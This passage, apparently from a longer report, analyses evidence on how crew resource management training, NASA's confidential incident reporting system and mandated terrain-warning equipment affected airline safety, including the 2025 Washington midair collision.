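Aviators' reactions to the training are weaker evidence than they look. O'Connor, Jones and colleagues (2012), in *An evaluation of the effectiveness of the crew resource management programme*, analysed 51,570 survey responses from US Navy and Marine Corps aviators. About 83 per cent agreed that the training was helping performance and safety. But average agreement across all the survey's questions was 85 per cent, so the training was rated no more favourably than the survey's other topics.

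Evidence on behaviour matters more, but pilots who cooperate well in a simulator while an examiner watches may not do so on an ordinary flight. Helmreich and his co-authors therefore preferred to watch crews on normal flights, with no penalty for poor performance. They report that training changed behaviour on these flights if it included simulator practice and regular refreshers. They also found that pilots' acceptance of the ideas declined over several years, even with refreshers, and that a small group at every airline rejected the ideas altogether. American courses fared worse abroad, especially in countries where juniors are reluctant to question a superior.

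Some recent work concerns the same middle levels. *Pilot Training Modalities in Aviation* (Szawranskyj and Choudhury) reviewed 22 studies from 2015 to 2024 and found that simulator and scenario training improved hazard recognition and decisions under stress. *An Integrative Review on the Effectiveness of Crew Resource Management* (Ra, 2025) covered 37 studies of how pilots work with cabin crew, but it is a narrative review and does not combine them into an estimate of the effect. Perkins, in a dissertation based on data from 1,600 pilots at a large American airline, argues that better interpersonal training would make pilots more likely to voice concerns. If she is right, decades of courses have not solved the problem that Tenerife exposed.

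### Early claims of fewer crashes

Some operators did report fewer accidents after training. The Flight Safety Foundation gives two examples from 1987 to 1990. At US Navy and Marine Corps helicopter units, the rate of mishaps involving aircrew error fell 28 per cent, from 7.01 to 5.05. After the manufacturer Bell began teaching judgement to helicopter pilots, the human-error accident rate of its Model 206 fell 36 per cent, from 3.9 to 2.49 per 100,000 flight hours. Neither example has a comparison group, and three years is short enough for chance to affect the rates.

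Later Navy studies reached conflicting conclusions. According to O'Connor and colleagues, Alkov and Gaynor reported in 1991 that aircrew-error mishaps had fallen, but Wiegmann and Shappell concluded in 1999 that the training had made no difference. The 2012 study examined 238 serious mishaps to fighters, other tactical aircraft and helicopters between 1997 and 2007. The yearly rates varied no more than would be expected by chance, so the study found no sign that risk had changed.

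The constant rate is almost no evidence against the training. The Navy introduced it in the late 1980s and barely changed the curriculum after 1999, so nearly everyone in the study had taken much the same course. One would expect a constant rate whether that course prevented half of all mishaps or none.

### Twenty years of airline mishaps

*Pilot Error in Air Carrier Mishaps* (Baker, Qiang and colleagues, 2008) provides the most detailed evidence from airlines. It covers 558 of the 604 accidents that the NTSB recorded for American airlines in 1983–2002. The other 46 were excluded, mostly for missing information. An experienced commercial pilot read the NTSB's account of each accident and noted any pilot errors the NTSB had identified. Baker and colleagues call these events mishaps because many were not crashes. A mishap could be a passenger breaking a leg in turbulence or a truck badly damaging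 a parked aircraft.

| | 1983–87 | 1988–92 | 1993–97 | 1998–2002 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mishaps with pilot error | 46 | 40 | 47 | 47 |
| Mishaps without pilot error | 64 | 70 | 105 | 139 |
| Share with pilot error | 42% | 36% | 31% | 25% |
| Rate with pilot error, per 10 million flights | 14.2 | 10.2 | 10.9 | 8.5 |
| Rate without pilot error, per 10 million flights | 19.8 | 17.9 | 24.2 | 25.2 |
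| Overall rate, per 10 million flights | 34.0 | 28.1 | 35.1 | 33.7 |

The number of pilot-error mishaps hardly changed, but flights increased by about 70 per cent, so the rate fell by 40 per cent. The share of mishaps involving pilot error also fell by 40 per cent. The rate is the better measure, since a share can fall just because other mishaps become more common. If the pilot-error rate had stayed at 14.2 while the rate of other mishaps rose as it did, the share would still have dropped from 42 to 36 per cent.

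Per 10 million flights, mishaps involving pilot error fell by 5.7 and those without it rose by 5.4, so the overall rate barely changed. The increase happened on the ground, according to the breakdown by type of error and phase of flight.

| Mishaps per 10 million flights | 1983–87 | 1998–2002 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor decisions by pilots | 6.2 | 1.8 | −71% |
| Poor decisions about weather (included above) | 4.6 | 1.1 | −76% |
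| Poor crew interaction | 2.8 | 0.9 | −68% |
| Mishandled wind or runway conditions | 2.5 | 0.54 | −78% |
| During take-off | 5.3 | 1.6 | −70% |
| While the aircraft was standing | 2.5 | 6.0 | +140% |
| While being pushed back from the gate | 0 | 3.1 | |

Mishaps while aircraft were standing or being pushed back rose by 6.6 per 10 million flights, and pilots were at fault in only about a tenth of them. Typically, a vehicle hit the aircraft or jet blast injured a ramp worker. Baker and colleagues point out that flights had increased faster than airport capacity, and suspect that ground staff and controllers were making more of the errors. Some human error may therefore have moved outside the cockpit, where a study of pilots would not measure it.

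Mishaps also became much less severe, which the flat total does not show. The captain died in 11.8 per cent of mishaps in 1983–87 and 1.6 per cent in 1998–2002, or about 13 deaths in the first period and 3 in the second. If damage to an aircraft at the gate replaces a take-off crash, the mishap rate stays the same but flying is much safer.

### Training or technology

Baker and colleagues think that better cockpit displays helped pilots avoid storms and know exactly where they were, and that crew resource management was probably an important factor in the decline in poor crew interaction. Milder weather cannot explain much of the improvement, because the share of mishaps in which weather played a part fell by only 17 per cent. But Baker and colleagues assigned credit by matching each type of error to the remedy designed for it, without comparing trained crews with untrained ones or new cockpits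 with old.

Even by that method, the part of the decline most clearly due to the training is small. Mishaps involving poor crew interaction fell by 1.9 per 10 million flights, a third of the fall in pilot-error mishaps and about 6 per cent of the original overall rate. Mishaps involving poor decisions about weather fell by 3.5 per 10 million. The training also teaches decision-making, so it may deserve some credit for that larger fall, but so may devices that show pilots where storms are.

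The crew interaction figure is also based on very few cases. The rates imply about nine such mishaps in the first five years and five in the last. If only those two periods are compared, the usual margin of error on the 68 per cent fall runs from 3 to 89 per cent. Baker and colleagues' own test gave a firmer result, with a probability of 0.003 that chance alone would produce such a pattern, but it relied on only 27 errors of this kind over the whole twenty years.

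About 70 per cent of the fall in the pilot-error rate had happened by 1988–92, well before the 1998 deadline. The FAA's requirement cannot have caused that part of the fall, although the voluntary courses could have. The data also lack a clean "before" period, because they begin two years after United started its course.

Automation complicates the comparison further. Many of the new, more computerised jets of the 1980s had no flight engineer. Even with little training, a two-person crew cannot repeat the Portland failure, in which the flight engineer did not speak up forcefully enough. Airlines also fitted older aircraft with warning systems, which could prevent some of the same accidents as crew training.

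Savage points out that airline equipment changed little between 1980 and 1996. Since so much of the fall came early, this counts somewhat against technology as the main cause. Automation also creates errors. A Flight Safety Foundation (1993) article warned that pilots who rely on it for long periods may become complacent and respond poorly in an emergency. Crews were taught to supervise the computer to prevent this, but Helmreich and his co-authors found that a significant percentage of the pilots they observed did not follow the advice.

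### What investigators count as pilot error

Baker and colleagues argue that the trend is unlikely to be an artefact, because the same person coded every case. That removes one source of inconsistency, but the coder could only record errors that the NTSB's investigators had identified. If investigators changed what they looked for, that change would appear in the data even if the coding was perfectly consistent.

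Estimates of how often human error causes accidents depend heavily on what one counts. A Flight Safety Foundation (1990) article put human error at 65 to 75 per cent of accident causes, "depending on whose statistics you listen to". Baker and colleagues found pilot error in at most 42 per cent of mishaps, but pilot error is a narrower category than human error, and many of their mishaps were minor.

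Changes in how investigators assign blame could have raised or lowered recorded pilot error. For example, if they increasingly blamed an airline's procedures for mistakes they would once have blamed on the captain, recorded pilot error would fall even if crews behaved the same. It may also have fallen because mishaps became milder, since investigators usually study a minor crash less thoroughly than a fatal one and may have missed more of the crew's errors.

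As crew resource management training spread, investigators had a new category of error to look for. GAO's *Aviation Safety*, a report on commuter pilots, noted that several recent investigations had cited problems with cockpit resource management rather than flying ability. The NTSB listed ineffective crew resource management among the causes of a 1993 crash of an FAA inspection aircraft, according to a later FAA report. If investigators became more alert to such failures, poor crew interaction declined more than the recorded figures suggest.

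The Navy's figures may show this. Successive studies attributed 45 per cent of major mishaps in 1986–90 to failures of crew resource management, 56 per cent in 1990–96 and 69 per cent in 1997–2007. The share may have risen because other causes declined faster, or because investigators learned to recognise the failures that the courses described. Both explanations seem more plausible than the training having made crews steadily worse at working together.

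The types of error in the airline study partly test whether investigators had simply become less willing to blame pilots. If they had, every type would probably have declined. Poor decisions and poor crew interaction did decline, which fits a real improvement in the skills that the training teaches, but carelessness and mishandling of the aircraft's motion, such as a poor response to a bounced landing, showed no trend. The result for carelessness is less favorable to the training, because a crew trained to check each other's work should catch mistakes like one that Baker and colleagues describe, in which a captain skipped the hydraulics check on his landing list and landed with the wheels up.

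### A study across airlines

The gradual spread of the training between 1981 and 1998 offered a better test, though nobody seems to have carried it out. A researcher would record when each airline began training its crews and apply difference in differences to the pilot-error rates, with airlines that had not yet started as the comparison group. In the notation used earlier for trend breaks, the model is

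log μ = log E + airline effect + year effect + δ·Trained

Here μ refers to one airline's pilot-error mishaps in one year, and E to its flights that year. The airline effect accounts for permanent differences between airlines. The year effect accounts for anything that changed for all airlines at once, including investigators' habits. Trained is 0 before an airline starts the course and 1 afterwards, so δ measures the effect of the training.

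The timing of the improvements would help distinguish between the explanations. Each airline's rate should have fallen after it began the training if training was responsible, or after it received new aircraft if new cockpits were responsible. A change in how investigators assigned blame would have lowered the recorded rate at all airlines at the same time, regardless of training.

The design has weaknesses. United adopted the training soon after a crash, so its record might have improved anyway through regression to the mean. Early adopters may also have bought new aircraft sooner, so the researcher would have to control for each airline's fleet. Pilots who changed employers would have taken their training with them, which would hide part of the benefit.

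Even without these problems, a moderate benefit would have been hard to detect. Suppose that for ten years half of all flights were at airlines with the training, and that pilot-error mishaps otherwise continued at their 1983–87 level of about nine a year. The untrained half would have about 46 mishaps. If the training cut the risk by 30 per cent, the trained half would have about 32. A standard test would detect that difference only about a third of the time, and less often after allowing for earlier differences between the airlines. If the training halved the risk, the test would detect the difference about four times in five.

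Helmreich and his co-authors argued that accident rates could never support strong conclusions about crew resource management training, because accidents are so rare and courses so varied. Observing ordinary flights at airlines that adopted the training at different times would have produced far more data, since crews make and correct small errors much more often than they crash. Researchers would still have had to show that fewer small errors lead to fewer crashes.

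## Confidential incident reporting

Confidential reporting also draws on the small errors that crews make and correct. If pilots describe these errors, someone may spot a hazard before it kills anyone. Whether this makes flying safer depends on what people do with the reports.

### The 1974 crash and the move to NASA

On 1 December 1974, the crew of TWA Flight 514 misunderstood air traffic control, descended too early on the way into Dulles airport, near Washington, and hit a mountain, killing 92 people. Six weeks before, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain, according to *NASA Aviation Safety Reporting System* (Connell, 2016), a presentation by the system's director at the time. United warned its own pilots but had no way to warn those at other airlines.

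Accounts differ on whether the FAA had the information. NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* describes it as shared only within United. Connell says the FAA had it too, and *Secret is safe*, a magazine article from AOPA, the American private pilots' association, adds that the agency did not know what to do with it. If so, the crash that prompted the reporting system followed a report that nobody acted on.

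The FAA opened its own reporting programme in May 1975 and promised not to discipline anyone who reported an incident within five days. Connell told General Aviation News (2012) that the programme received no reports because pilots would not confess to an agency that could take away their licences. NASA took over collecting the reports in April 1976. It had no power to punish pilots, and it wanted the data for research on human error. The FAA still pays for most of the work.

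NASA received about 400 reports a month from the start. The FAA's programme lasted less than a year, and the account of its failure comes from the head of the programme that replaced it, but the contrast is good evidence that people report more when the recipient cannot punish them.

### What protection a reporter gets

Federal rules bar the FAA from using the reports in enforcement, except for accidents and crimes. The FAA can still learn of a violation in some other way, such as from radar, and record it against the pilot. But it waives the fine or licence suspension if the pilot meets four conditions:

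- The violation was inadvertent.
- It did not involve a crime or an accident, or reveal that the pilot was unqualified.
- The FAA has not found the pilot in violation during the previous five years.
- The pilot sent NASA a report within ten days of the violation, or of learning about it.

The original waiver was broader. When the FAA moved to narrow it in 1979, the president of the private pilots' association told Congress that this would damage safety. Reporting grew anyway, to 8,841 reports a month in 2023.

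The waiver also affects which events pilots report to NASA. It gives a pilot who has strayed from an assigned altitude a personal reason to file a report, but a pilot who notices a confusing chart without making a mistake would report it only to help others.

### From a report to an alert

Two NASA analysts, typically experienced pilots, controllers or mechanics, read each report within five working days. They group reports of the same event and choose some for detailed study. An analyst may call the reporter to clarify what happened. NASA then removes the identifying details, returns the part of the form with the reporter's name, and destroys the original. The reporter keeps the returned part as proof for the waiver.

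If a report describes a continuing hazard, such as a faulty navigation aid or a confusing procedure, NASA sends an alert to whoever can fix it, but cannot order them to act. It issues a bulletin for urgent hazards and a notice for others, and discusses some of them with the FAA in a monthly teleconference. By the end of 2023, it had received 2,068,784 reports and sent 7,436 alerts, or one for every 278 reports.

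Connell gives the results for 2006–2015. NASA issued 2,212 alerts in those ten years and received 939 replies.

| Reply | Share of replies |
|---|---|
| Took action because of the alert | 21% |
| Began action because of the alert | 11% |
| Had already begun to act | 15% |
| Was still investigating | 5% |
| Saw no problem, could not resolve it or lacked jurisdiction | 13% |
| Disputed the facts | 22% |
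| Needed more information to act | 12% |
| No response expected | 1% |

Recipients therefore credited about 300 alerts with prompting action, which is 14 per cent of all alerts, or about 30 a year. The number that led to action could be higher, since some recipients may have fixed a hazard without replying.

The fixes are often modest. After one alert in 2023, Los Angeles airport agreed to enlarge a painted X on closed pavement and move it nearer the runway edge, so that pilots would not mistake the area for a taxiway. After another, the FAA found that two of its charts showed different directions for the same holding pattern, and arranged to correct them. Either problem could have contributed to an accident, but nobody can say how likely that was.

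Confidentiality probably makes some hazards harder to fix. A third of the replies disputed the facts or asked for more information, and once NASA has destroyed the identifying details, nobody can contact the reporter. *The US Aviation Safety Reporting System*, a paper on an evaluation of the alert process by the FAA and NASA, describes the limits set by immunity and confidentiality as a main obstacle to improving the process.

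### Why more reports do not mean more safety

The number of reports is the product of three things:

reports = flights × hazardous events per flight × share of events reported

Suppose a country starts with a million flights a year, two hazardous events per thousand flights, and one event in ten reported. It receives 200 reports. The table shows four ways the total could rise to 300.

| | Flights | Events per 1,000 flights | Share reported | Reports |
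|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 1 million | 2 | 10% | 200 |
| Staff trust the system more | 1 million | 2 | 15% | 300 |
| Traffic grows | 1.5 million | 2 | 10% | 300 |
| Flying becomes more dangerous | 1 million | 3 | 10% | 300 |
| Danger halves and trust triples | 1 million | 1 | 30% | 300 |

A 50 per cent rise in incident reports can occur whether the system is becoming safer, becoming more dangerous or not changing at all. A fall is just as ambiguous, because people may stop reporting when their reports lead to no action.

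The number of reports NASA receives can change for reasons other than a change in safety. Reports fell by 39 per cent between 2019 and 2020, from 107,879 to 65,656, as the pandemic grounded much of the world's fleet. Controllers supplied about 1 per cent of reports until the FAA gave them their own no-blame programme, which forwards copies to NASA. Their share then rose to about 10 per cent, according to the Flight Safety Foundation, though this did not mean that they were making ten times as many errors.

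NASA nevertheless described the high number of reports in 2023 as a sign of a "healthy safety culture", according to AVweb's *NASA Says ASRS Record Numbers Reflect ‘Healthy Safety Culture’*. That may be right, but reports had risen by 62 per cent since 2020 largely as flights returned, and the 2023 total of 106,087 was still slightly below that of 2019. To tell whether more reports reflect greater trust in the system or more danger, one needs a count of hazardous events that does not depend on people choosing to report them.

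### Airline programmes and voluntary disclosure

Many airlines now run their own reporting programmes in partnership with the FAA and the unions. By 2016, 110 operators had 254 of these programmes, including 104 for pilots and 70 for mechanics, and most programmes sent copies of their reports to NASA. An airline can question its staff and change its procedures, which NASA cannot do.

Airlines also use software to search flight recorder data from ordinary flights for events such as an unstable approach or a warning from the collision avoidance system. This finds events that the crew did not notice or chose not to report, but it rarely shows why they happened, which a pilot's report can explain.

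Under a separate FAA arrangement for companies, an airline that discovers it has broken a rule and tells the agency before the agency finds out generally escapes a penalty. The FAA writes a letter recording the violation and discards it after a year if the violation does not recur, according to the FAA's *Voluntary Disclosure Reporting Program*.

Mills and Reiss (2014), in *Secondary learning and the unintended benefits of collaborative mechanisms*, identified a benefit of such programmes beyond the disclosures. The FAA also learns about an airline's safety culture by seeing what the airline finds and how it responds. This could help inspectors decide where to look, but any effect on the accident rate would be indirect.

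In an earlier study of three programmes, *The Promise of Collaborative Voluntary Partnerships*, Mills concluded that the programmes made a worthwhile contribution to airline safety but should complement ordinary regulation, not replace it. FAA officials told him that the airlines' reporting programmes were the "crown jewel" of the voluntary schemes, though he found that several problems kept the agency from getting their full benefit.

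The risk of leniency is that an airline might disclose a violation to avoid the penalty and then do little about it. Congress has required a supervisor to approve each disclosure after an inspector's first review. It also told the Department of Transportation's inspector general to study whether the FAA checks that airlines' corrective actions work, according to the statute reproduced in PocketLaw's *Protection of voluntarily submitted information*.

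### Evidence on accident rates

No study appears to link the adoption of confidential reporting to a fall in accident rates, either across airlines or across countries. On the twentieth anniversary of its reporting system, NASA wrote in its newsletter that the system had "without any doubt" saved lives. This is plausible, given the hazards that people fixed after alerts, but it gives no estimate of how many lives were saved.

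The closest study, *Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near‐Misses* (Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley, 2016), examined 64 airlines over 1990–2007 and found that they became safer after their own accidents and those of other airlines. But they learned from near misses only when the signs of danger were obvious. The paper cites research in which crews made at least one potentially hazardous error on 68 per cent of flights, nearly always without an accident. Reporting systems exist largely to draw lessons from such unremarkable events, so the result suggests that collecting reports of them is not enough, though the study did not measure the effect of any reporting system.

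The effect of confidential reporting is hard to measure by comparing countries that adopted it at different times. Britain started in 1982, Canada in 1985, Australia in 1988, Brazil in 1997 and Japan in 1999. Most of these countries have too few fatal accidents for a moderate effect to show. NASA's alerts also reach manufacturers and airlines abroad, so countries without their own system may benefit from the American one.

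The airline programmes allow a more promising comparison, because in 2016 many airlines had a programme for pilots but not for mechanics. If reporting prevents errors, pilots' errors should have declined relative to mechanics' errors at those airlines, and both should have declined where both groups had a programme. The comparison would control for improvements in management, which should reduce both kinds of error, but not for new cockpit equipment, which mainly reduces pilots' errors.

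### The Washington collision

On 29 January 2025, an Army helicopter collided with a regional jet near Washington's Reagan airport. The helicopter was flying along Route 4, a charted path down the Potomac River that crossed beneath the approach to runway 33. At the route's maximum altitude of 200 feet, a helicopter over the eastern shore was only about 75 feet below a landing aeroplane. The two aircraft collided at about 278 feet.

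Several sets of data already showed the danger. The figures below come from *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision* (Homendy, 2026), the NTSB chairwoman's testimony to Congress on the investigators' analysis.

| Source | Period | What it recorded near the airport | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline pilots' reports | Feb 2020–Oct 2024 | Close calls between helicopters and aeroplanes | 18 a year |
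| Radar | 2018–2025 | Helicopters on two routes within 500 feet of an arriving or departing aeroplane | 5.6 a month |
| Collision avoidance systems | Apr 2023–Mar 2025 | Instructions to a crew to take evasive action | 15 a month |
| FAA risk-detection software | Oct 2021–Dec 2024 | Helicopters and aeroplanes within a nautical mile sideways and 400 feet vertically | 390 a month |

Comparing 18 reports a year with 390 encounters a month understates the value of voluntary reporting, because most of those encounters were not near collisions. Gizmodo's *FAA Could Have Prevented Fatal D.C. Plane Collision, Investigation Finds* gives a total of 15,214 encounters, of which 85 were serious, or about 26 serious encounters a year. Pilots did not necessarily report those same encounters, but their reports were frequent enough to show a recurring problem.

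Controllers also filed 520 reports about the airport through their confidential programme between January 2011 and August 2023. After a near miss in 2013 at almost the same spot as the later collision, a working group of controllers proposed moving Route 4 or closing that section of it. FAA managers did not adopt the proposal, and members of the group recalled getting no explanation. The group also asked for warnings of collision "hotspots" on the helicopter chart, but the FAA refused because it used that term for hazards on the ground.

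The FAA's automated system failed at a different point, when staff reviewed its reports. Between June 2022 and May 2025 it generated 874 reports of potential risk around the airport, and the reviewers classified none as a near midair collision. They mostly checked whether anyone had broken a rule, and did not normally look up the voluntary reports. Pilots could follow every rule and still come dangerously close, because the rules let a helicopter pilot take responsibility for seeing and avoiding an aeroplane.

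In the Army, reporting failed at an earlier stage, because pilots hardly reported at all. The helicopter's brigade had no record of a near-collision report from the Washington area, and its pilots had filed no hazard reports of any kind in the year before the crash. The pilots told investigators that they felt free to raise concerns, so fear does not seem to explain the lack of reports. Some may not have known that anything had happened, because the crew of a helicopter without a collision avoidance system gets no alert when it sets off an airliner's alarm. One helicopter operator changed its procedures as soon as it learned that its aircraft were causing these alarms.

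The statement of probable cause in the NTSB's *Midair Collision PSA Airlines Bombardier CRJ700 Airplane and Sikorsky UH-60 Military Helicopter* first lists the route's position and the FAA's failures to review the data and act on recommendations. It also cites the heavy reliance on pilots to see and avoid each other, the helicopter crew's failure to do so, the controllers' workload and the Army's failure to warn pilots about altimeter errors.

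The warnings were less clear at the time than they seem now. Thousands of encounters had ended safely, and without a standard definition of "too close", the FAA could not easily tell whether Reagan was worse than other airports. But controllers had identified both the place and the remedy years before the collision. The obstacle was not technical, since the FAA removed that section of Route 4 from its charts 44 days after the collision.

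NASA's lack of authority cannot explain this failure either, because the FAA had the data and the power to move the route. Keeping the collector of reports separate from the regulator encourages people to report, but someone with authority still has to judge the danger and accept the drawbacks of removing it. One crash is not enough to estimate how often that step fails, and crash investigations leave out the hazards that someone fixed in time.

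The NTSB has recommended a public database of close encounters, based on an objective definition, and prompt notice to everyone involved in one. It also wants the Army to find out why its pilots do not report. Research on other pilots suggests that effort, fear of consequences and doubt that anything will change discourage reporting. These measures would improve the information, but the dispute over the route has continued since the crash. *New Report Highlights Continued Aviation Safety Concerns at Reagan National* (Daleo, 2026) reports that a National Academies review still found hazardous gaps around the airport in November 2026, and AIN's *Task Group* (2026) describes an unresolved conflict over the altitudes required on helicopter routes.

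## Aircraft equipment and the rules that required it

Seventeen days after TWA Flight 514 crashed in December 1974, the FAA published a rule requiring airlines to install a device that warns pilots when they are about to hit the ground. The TWA jet did not have one, according to AOPA. The FAA already had studies and recommendations from earlier crashes, so this one probably hurried the rule more than it caused it. The crash also led to a reporting system, so if such crashes became rarer after 1975, either the device or the reporting system could be the reason.

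Better equipment is the main alternative to institutions as an explanation for safer flying. Terrain crashes are a good test of the two explanations because one device is designed specifically to prevent them, and the FAA required it on different aircraft at different dates.

### How terrain warnings work

In controlled flight into terrain, a qualified crew unknowingly flies a sound aircraft into the ground, water or an obstacle. The ground proximity warning system of the 1970s relies on a radio altimeter, which measures height above the surface directly below. The FAA's *Terrain Awareness and Warning System* (1998), the proposal for a later rule, describes two weaknesses in the older system. The older system gives little or no warning of a steep mountainside ahead. To avoid false alarms, it also mutes its warnings during some landing approaches once the wheels and flaps are down, so a crew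 descending steadily towards ground with no runway would hear no warning.

Honeywell's map-based system, developed in the 1990s, compares the aircraft's position and path with a stored map of the terrain and shows nearby high ground on a cockpit screen. It sounds alerts about 60 and 30 seconds before impact. The older system typically gave 20 seconds or less, and the pilot and aircraft need 12 to 15 seconds to react. At 250 knots, an aircraft travels nearly eight kilometres in 60 seconds, which leaves room for a gentle climb. Honeywell could have set the alerts earlier, but that would have caused more false alarms, and pilots who hear too many ignore the system or switch it off.

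### Terrain crashes before and after the rules

| FAA rule | Aircraft | Required device |
|---|---|---|
| 1974 | Large airliners, and large jets in charter and commuter service | Ground proximity system |
| 1978 | Smaller charter and commuter jets with at least 10 passenger seats | Ground proximity system, or a simpler device that calls out altitudes |
| 1992 | Charter and commuter turboprops with at least 10 seats | Ground proximity system |
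| 2000, with a final deadline of March 2005 | All jet and turboprop airliners, and most other such aeroplanes with at least 6 seats | Map-based system |

The trade publication Airport Technology gives figures for fatal terrain crashes of large passenger aircraft in the United States before and after the 1974 rule. Such crashes averaged 3.5 a year in 1946–55, then apparently about two a year until 1974, and there were none in American airspace from then until about 2006. The first drop came before the warning device, and the article attributes it to better radio navigation and to pressurised cabins, which let aircraft fly above the weather.

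The second drop looks like a clear break in the trend, but the article gives no source for its count. The count also leaves out crashes abroad, such as the 1995 crash of an American Airlines Boeing 757 near Cali, Colombia, which killed 159 people. It must also exclude overseas territories or foreign airlines, because it omits the Korean Air 747 that hit a hill on Guam in 1997.

Official counts from the Commercial Aviation Safety Team begin too late to test the 1974 rule, but they show that terrain crashes continued after it. ICAO's *Fatality Risk Overview* lists eleven terrain accidents involving U.S. airlines from 1987 to 2000, nine of which killed people on board. Some may have involved commuter turboprops, which were exempt from the rule until 1992.

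The Volpe Center, a government research laboratory, modelled 44 crashes into terrain in 1985–94 involving small private and business aircraft that had no warning system. It estimated that the older system could have prevented 33 of the crashes and the map-based system 42.

Volpe also studied nine airline crashes from around the world. The older system should have prevented four of them, but in two it had failed or someone had disconnected it, and in the other two poorly coordinated crews did not react decisively to the warning. The models therefore measure what the device can do when it works and the crew responds, conditions that depend partly on maintenance and training.

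*Implementation of Terrain Awareness and Warning System (TAWS)* (Potter 2006) reports that no American aircraft with the map-based system had flown into terrain by May 2006. The final deadline had passed only 14 months earlier. At the 1987–2000 rate of about 0.8 accidents a year, airlines would have had about a 40 per cent chance of going 14 months without one even if the system had no effect. Many aircraft had carried the system for longer, so the record is stronger evidence than that figure implies.

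The worldwide figures are more convincing. Airbus reports that the rate of fatal terrain crashes fell 94 per cent in twenty years, as the share of jet flights with terrain warnings and navigation computers rose from 68 to 99 per cent. If this equipment prevented 95 per cent of terrain crashes and nothing else changed, its spread would have cut the rate by about 83 per cent. The actual fall was larger, but the latest ten-year rate is based on only about two crashes, so the difference could be due to chance.

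### What airlines would have done without a mandate

According to the Flight Safety Foundation, airlines began installing the ground proximity system voluntarily after a 1972 crash in the Florida Everglades. Some of the benefit would therefore have come without the rule, although airlines had not finished by December 1974, as the TWA jet shows.

Voluntary adoption of the map-based system is better documented. *Improving Air Safety*, an early 2001 article by Oster, Zorn and Strong in *Issues in Science and Technology*, says American airlines had gone beyond FAA requirements by installing it. FlightGlobal reported that Honeywell already had almost 11,000 orders when the rule appeared in March 2000. Not all of those orders were purely voluntary, since the FAA had proposed the rule in August 1998 and buyers could expect it.

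Owners of smaller aircraft were less willing. NBAA (2000), the business aviation association, complained that the rule ignored its members' excellent safety record. Parachuting operators and their customers sent 254 form letters against it. FAA's *Terrain Awareness and Warning System* (2000) exempted parachuting, crop spraying and firefighting. It rejected a general exemption for business aircraft but let them use a cheaper version of the equipment.

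None of Volpe's 44 crashed aircraft had even the older system, which suggests that few of these owners had bought it, although it had been available for more than a decade. If a fifth of such aircraft had carried it and it prevented three quarters of terrain crashes, the chance that all 44 would lack it would be only about 7 per cent, so the true share was probably lower. The mandate therefore probably mattered most for business aircraft, whose crashes do not appear in airline statistics.

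### Why the credit cannot be divided

The rule of 2000 needed several organisations to act in turn.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| December 1995 | The American Airlines jet crashed near Cali. Its ground proximity system sounded too late. |
| 1996 | The NTSB asked the FAA to study the map-based system and require it if it worked. |
| 1996 | The FAA commissioned the Volpe studies. |
| August 1998 | The FAA proposed the rule. |
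| March 2000 | The FAA issued the rule. |
| March 2005 | The last deadline for older aircraft passed. |

Anyone who asks whether technology or institutions prevented the later crashes assumes that each contributed a separate share. Suppose a fleet would have 100 terrain crashes without any device, the device prevents 95 per cent of them, and operators would voluntarily install it on the aircraft that make 90 per cent of flights.

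| | Crashes |
|---|---|
| No device | 100 |
| Device, no mandate | 14.5 |
| Device and mandate | 5 |

All 95 prevented crashes would have happened without the invention, and 9.5 of them would have happened without the mandate. The two contributions add up to more than the total improvement because the mandate has no effect without the device. Although the mandate accounts for only a tenth of the benefit, there would be almost three times as many crashes without it.

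Investigators also contributed by identifying the hazard and pressing for a remedy, although the FAA did not always act quickly. The NTSB recommended ground proximity warning systems for business jets after a 1991 crash. In 1994 a Learjet without such a system crashed near Dulles airport, killing 12 people. The FAA did not require terrain warnings on such aircraft until 2000.

Lagos, Motevalli and colleagues (2006), in *Review and Analysis of the Effects of Major Aviation Accidents*, traced how crashes lead to new rules. They began with 137 events from 1988 to 2003, asked experts which had changed policy, regulation or technology, and narrowed the list to 14, including Cali. They concluded that the reforms were reactive. But they chose the accidents because reforms had followed, so the study cannot show how often a crash leads to reform or how many reforms happen without a crash.

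### Collision avoidance, engines and simulators

Collision avoidance systems warn pilots of nearby aircraft without relying on air traffic control. Airport Technology credits them with helping to almost eliminate fatal midair collisions, and notes that no American airline had been in one since 1978. But the FAA was still revising the installation schedule in 1990 (*TCAS II Implementation Schedule*), so the systems cannot explain most of the first twelve years of that record. The record ended with the Washington collision of January 2025.

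The improvement in engine reliability did not depend on a safety mandate, because airlines had commercial reasons to buy jets. Before jets, engine failures caused an average of 3.5 fatal accidents a year in the United States. In the twenty years to about 2006, they caused only two in total on American jet airliners. Most of that benefit came early. In 1987–2000, engine failures accounted for only 1 per cent of the risk of death on American airlines, so better engines could add little to the later gains.

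Simulators are equipment too, but they improve safety through training. They let crews practise engine failures and sudden wind changes that would be too dangerous to rehearse in the air.

### Accident rates by aircraft generation

Airbus's fatal accident rate falls with each generation of jet. Its rate for all aircraft destroyed or damaged beyond repair also falls, from 4.48 per million flights in the first generation to 3.24, 0.44 and 0.10 in the next three. The rates for the first two generations come from earlier decades, when airports, training and air traffic control were also different.

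Airbus reports that fourth-generation aircraft had a 91 per cent lower rate of fatal accidents from loss of control than third-generation aircraft over the same decade, 2016–2025. The fourth generation has computerised controls that are meant to prevent loss of control.

The generations below are Airbus's. Boeing gives accident rates for individual models over their whole service lives, and these make the improvement from the third generation to the fourth look smaller.

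| Aircraft | Generation | Aircraft lost with deaths on board, per million departures | All aircraft lost, per million departures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 727 | Second | 0.72 | 1.25 |
| 737-100 and -200 | Second | 0.87 | 1.76 |
| 737-300 to -500 | Third | 0.27 | 0.88 |
| 737-600 to -900 | Third | 0.08 | 0.16 |
| A320 family, earlier models | Fourth | 0.07 | 0.17 |

The later third-generation 737s have a fatal loss rate 70 per cent below that of the earlier third-generation 737s, and almost the same as the A320's. The A320 entered service earlier, when flying was more dangerous, so this comparison may understate its advantage. Even so, much of the improvement evidently happened within a generation of aircraft, whether through updated equipment, better training or safer airlines.

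Older jets are also used for different work. All three fatal accidents that Boeing and Airbus counted in 2025 involved third-generation aircraft. One was the Washington collision. The other two involved cargo jets more than thirty years old, one that lost an engine on take-off and one that veered off a runway. Fourth-generation flight controls would not obviously have prevented any of the three. Both manufacturers excluded the Air India crash, which involved a fourth-generation Boeing 787.

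### How the safety team chose its measures

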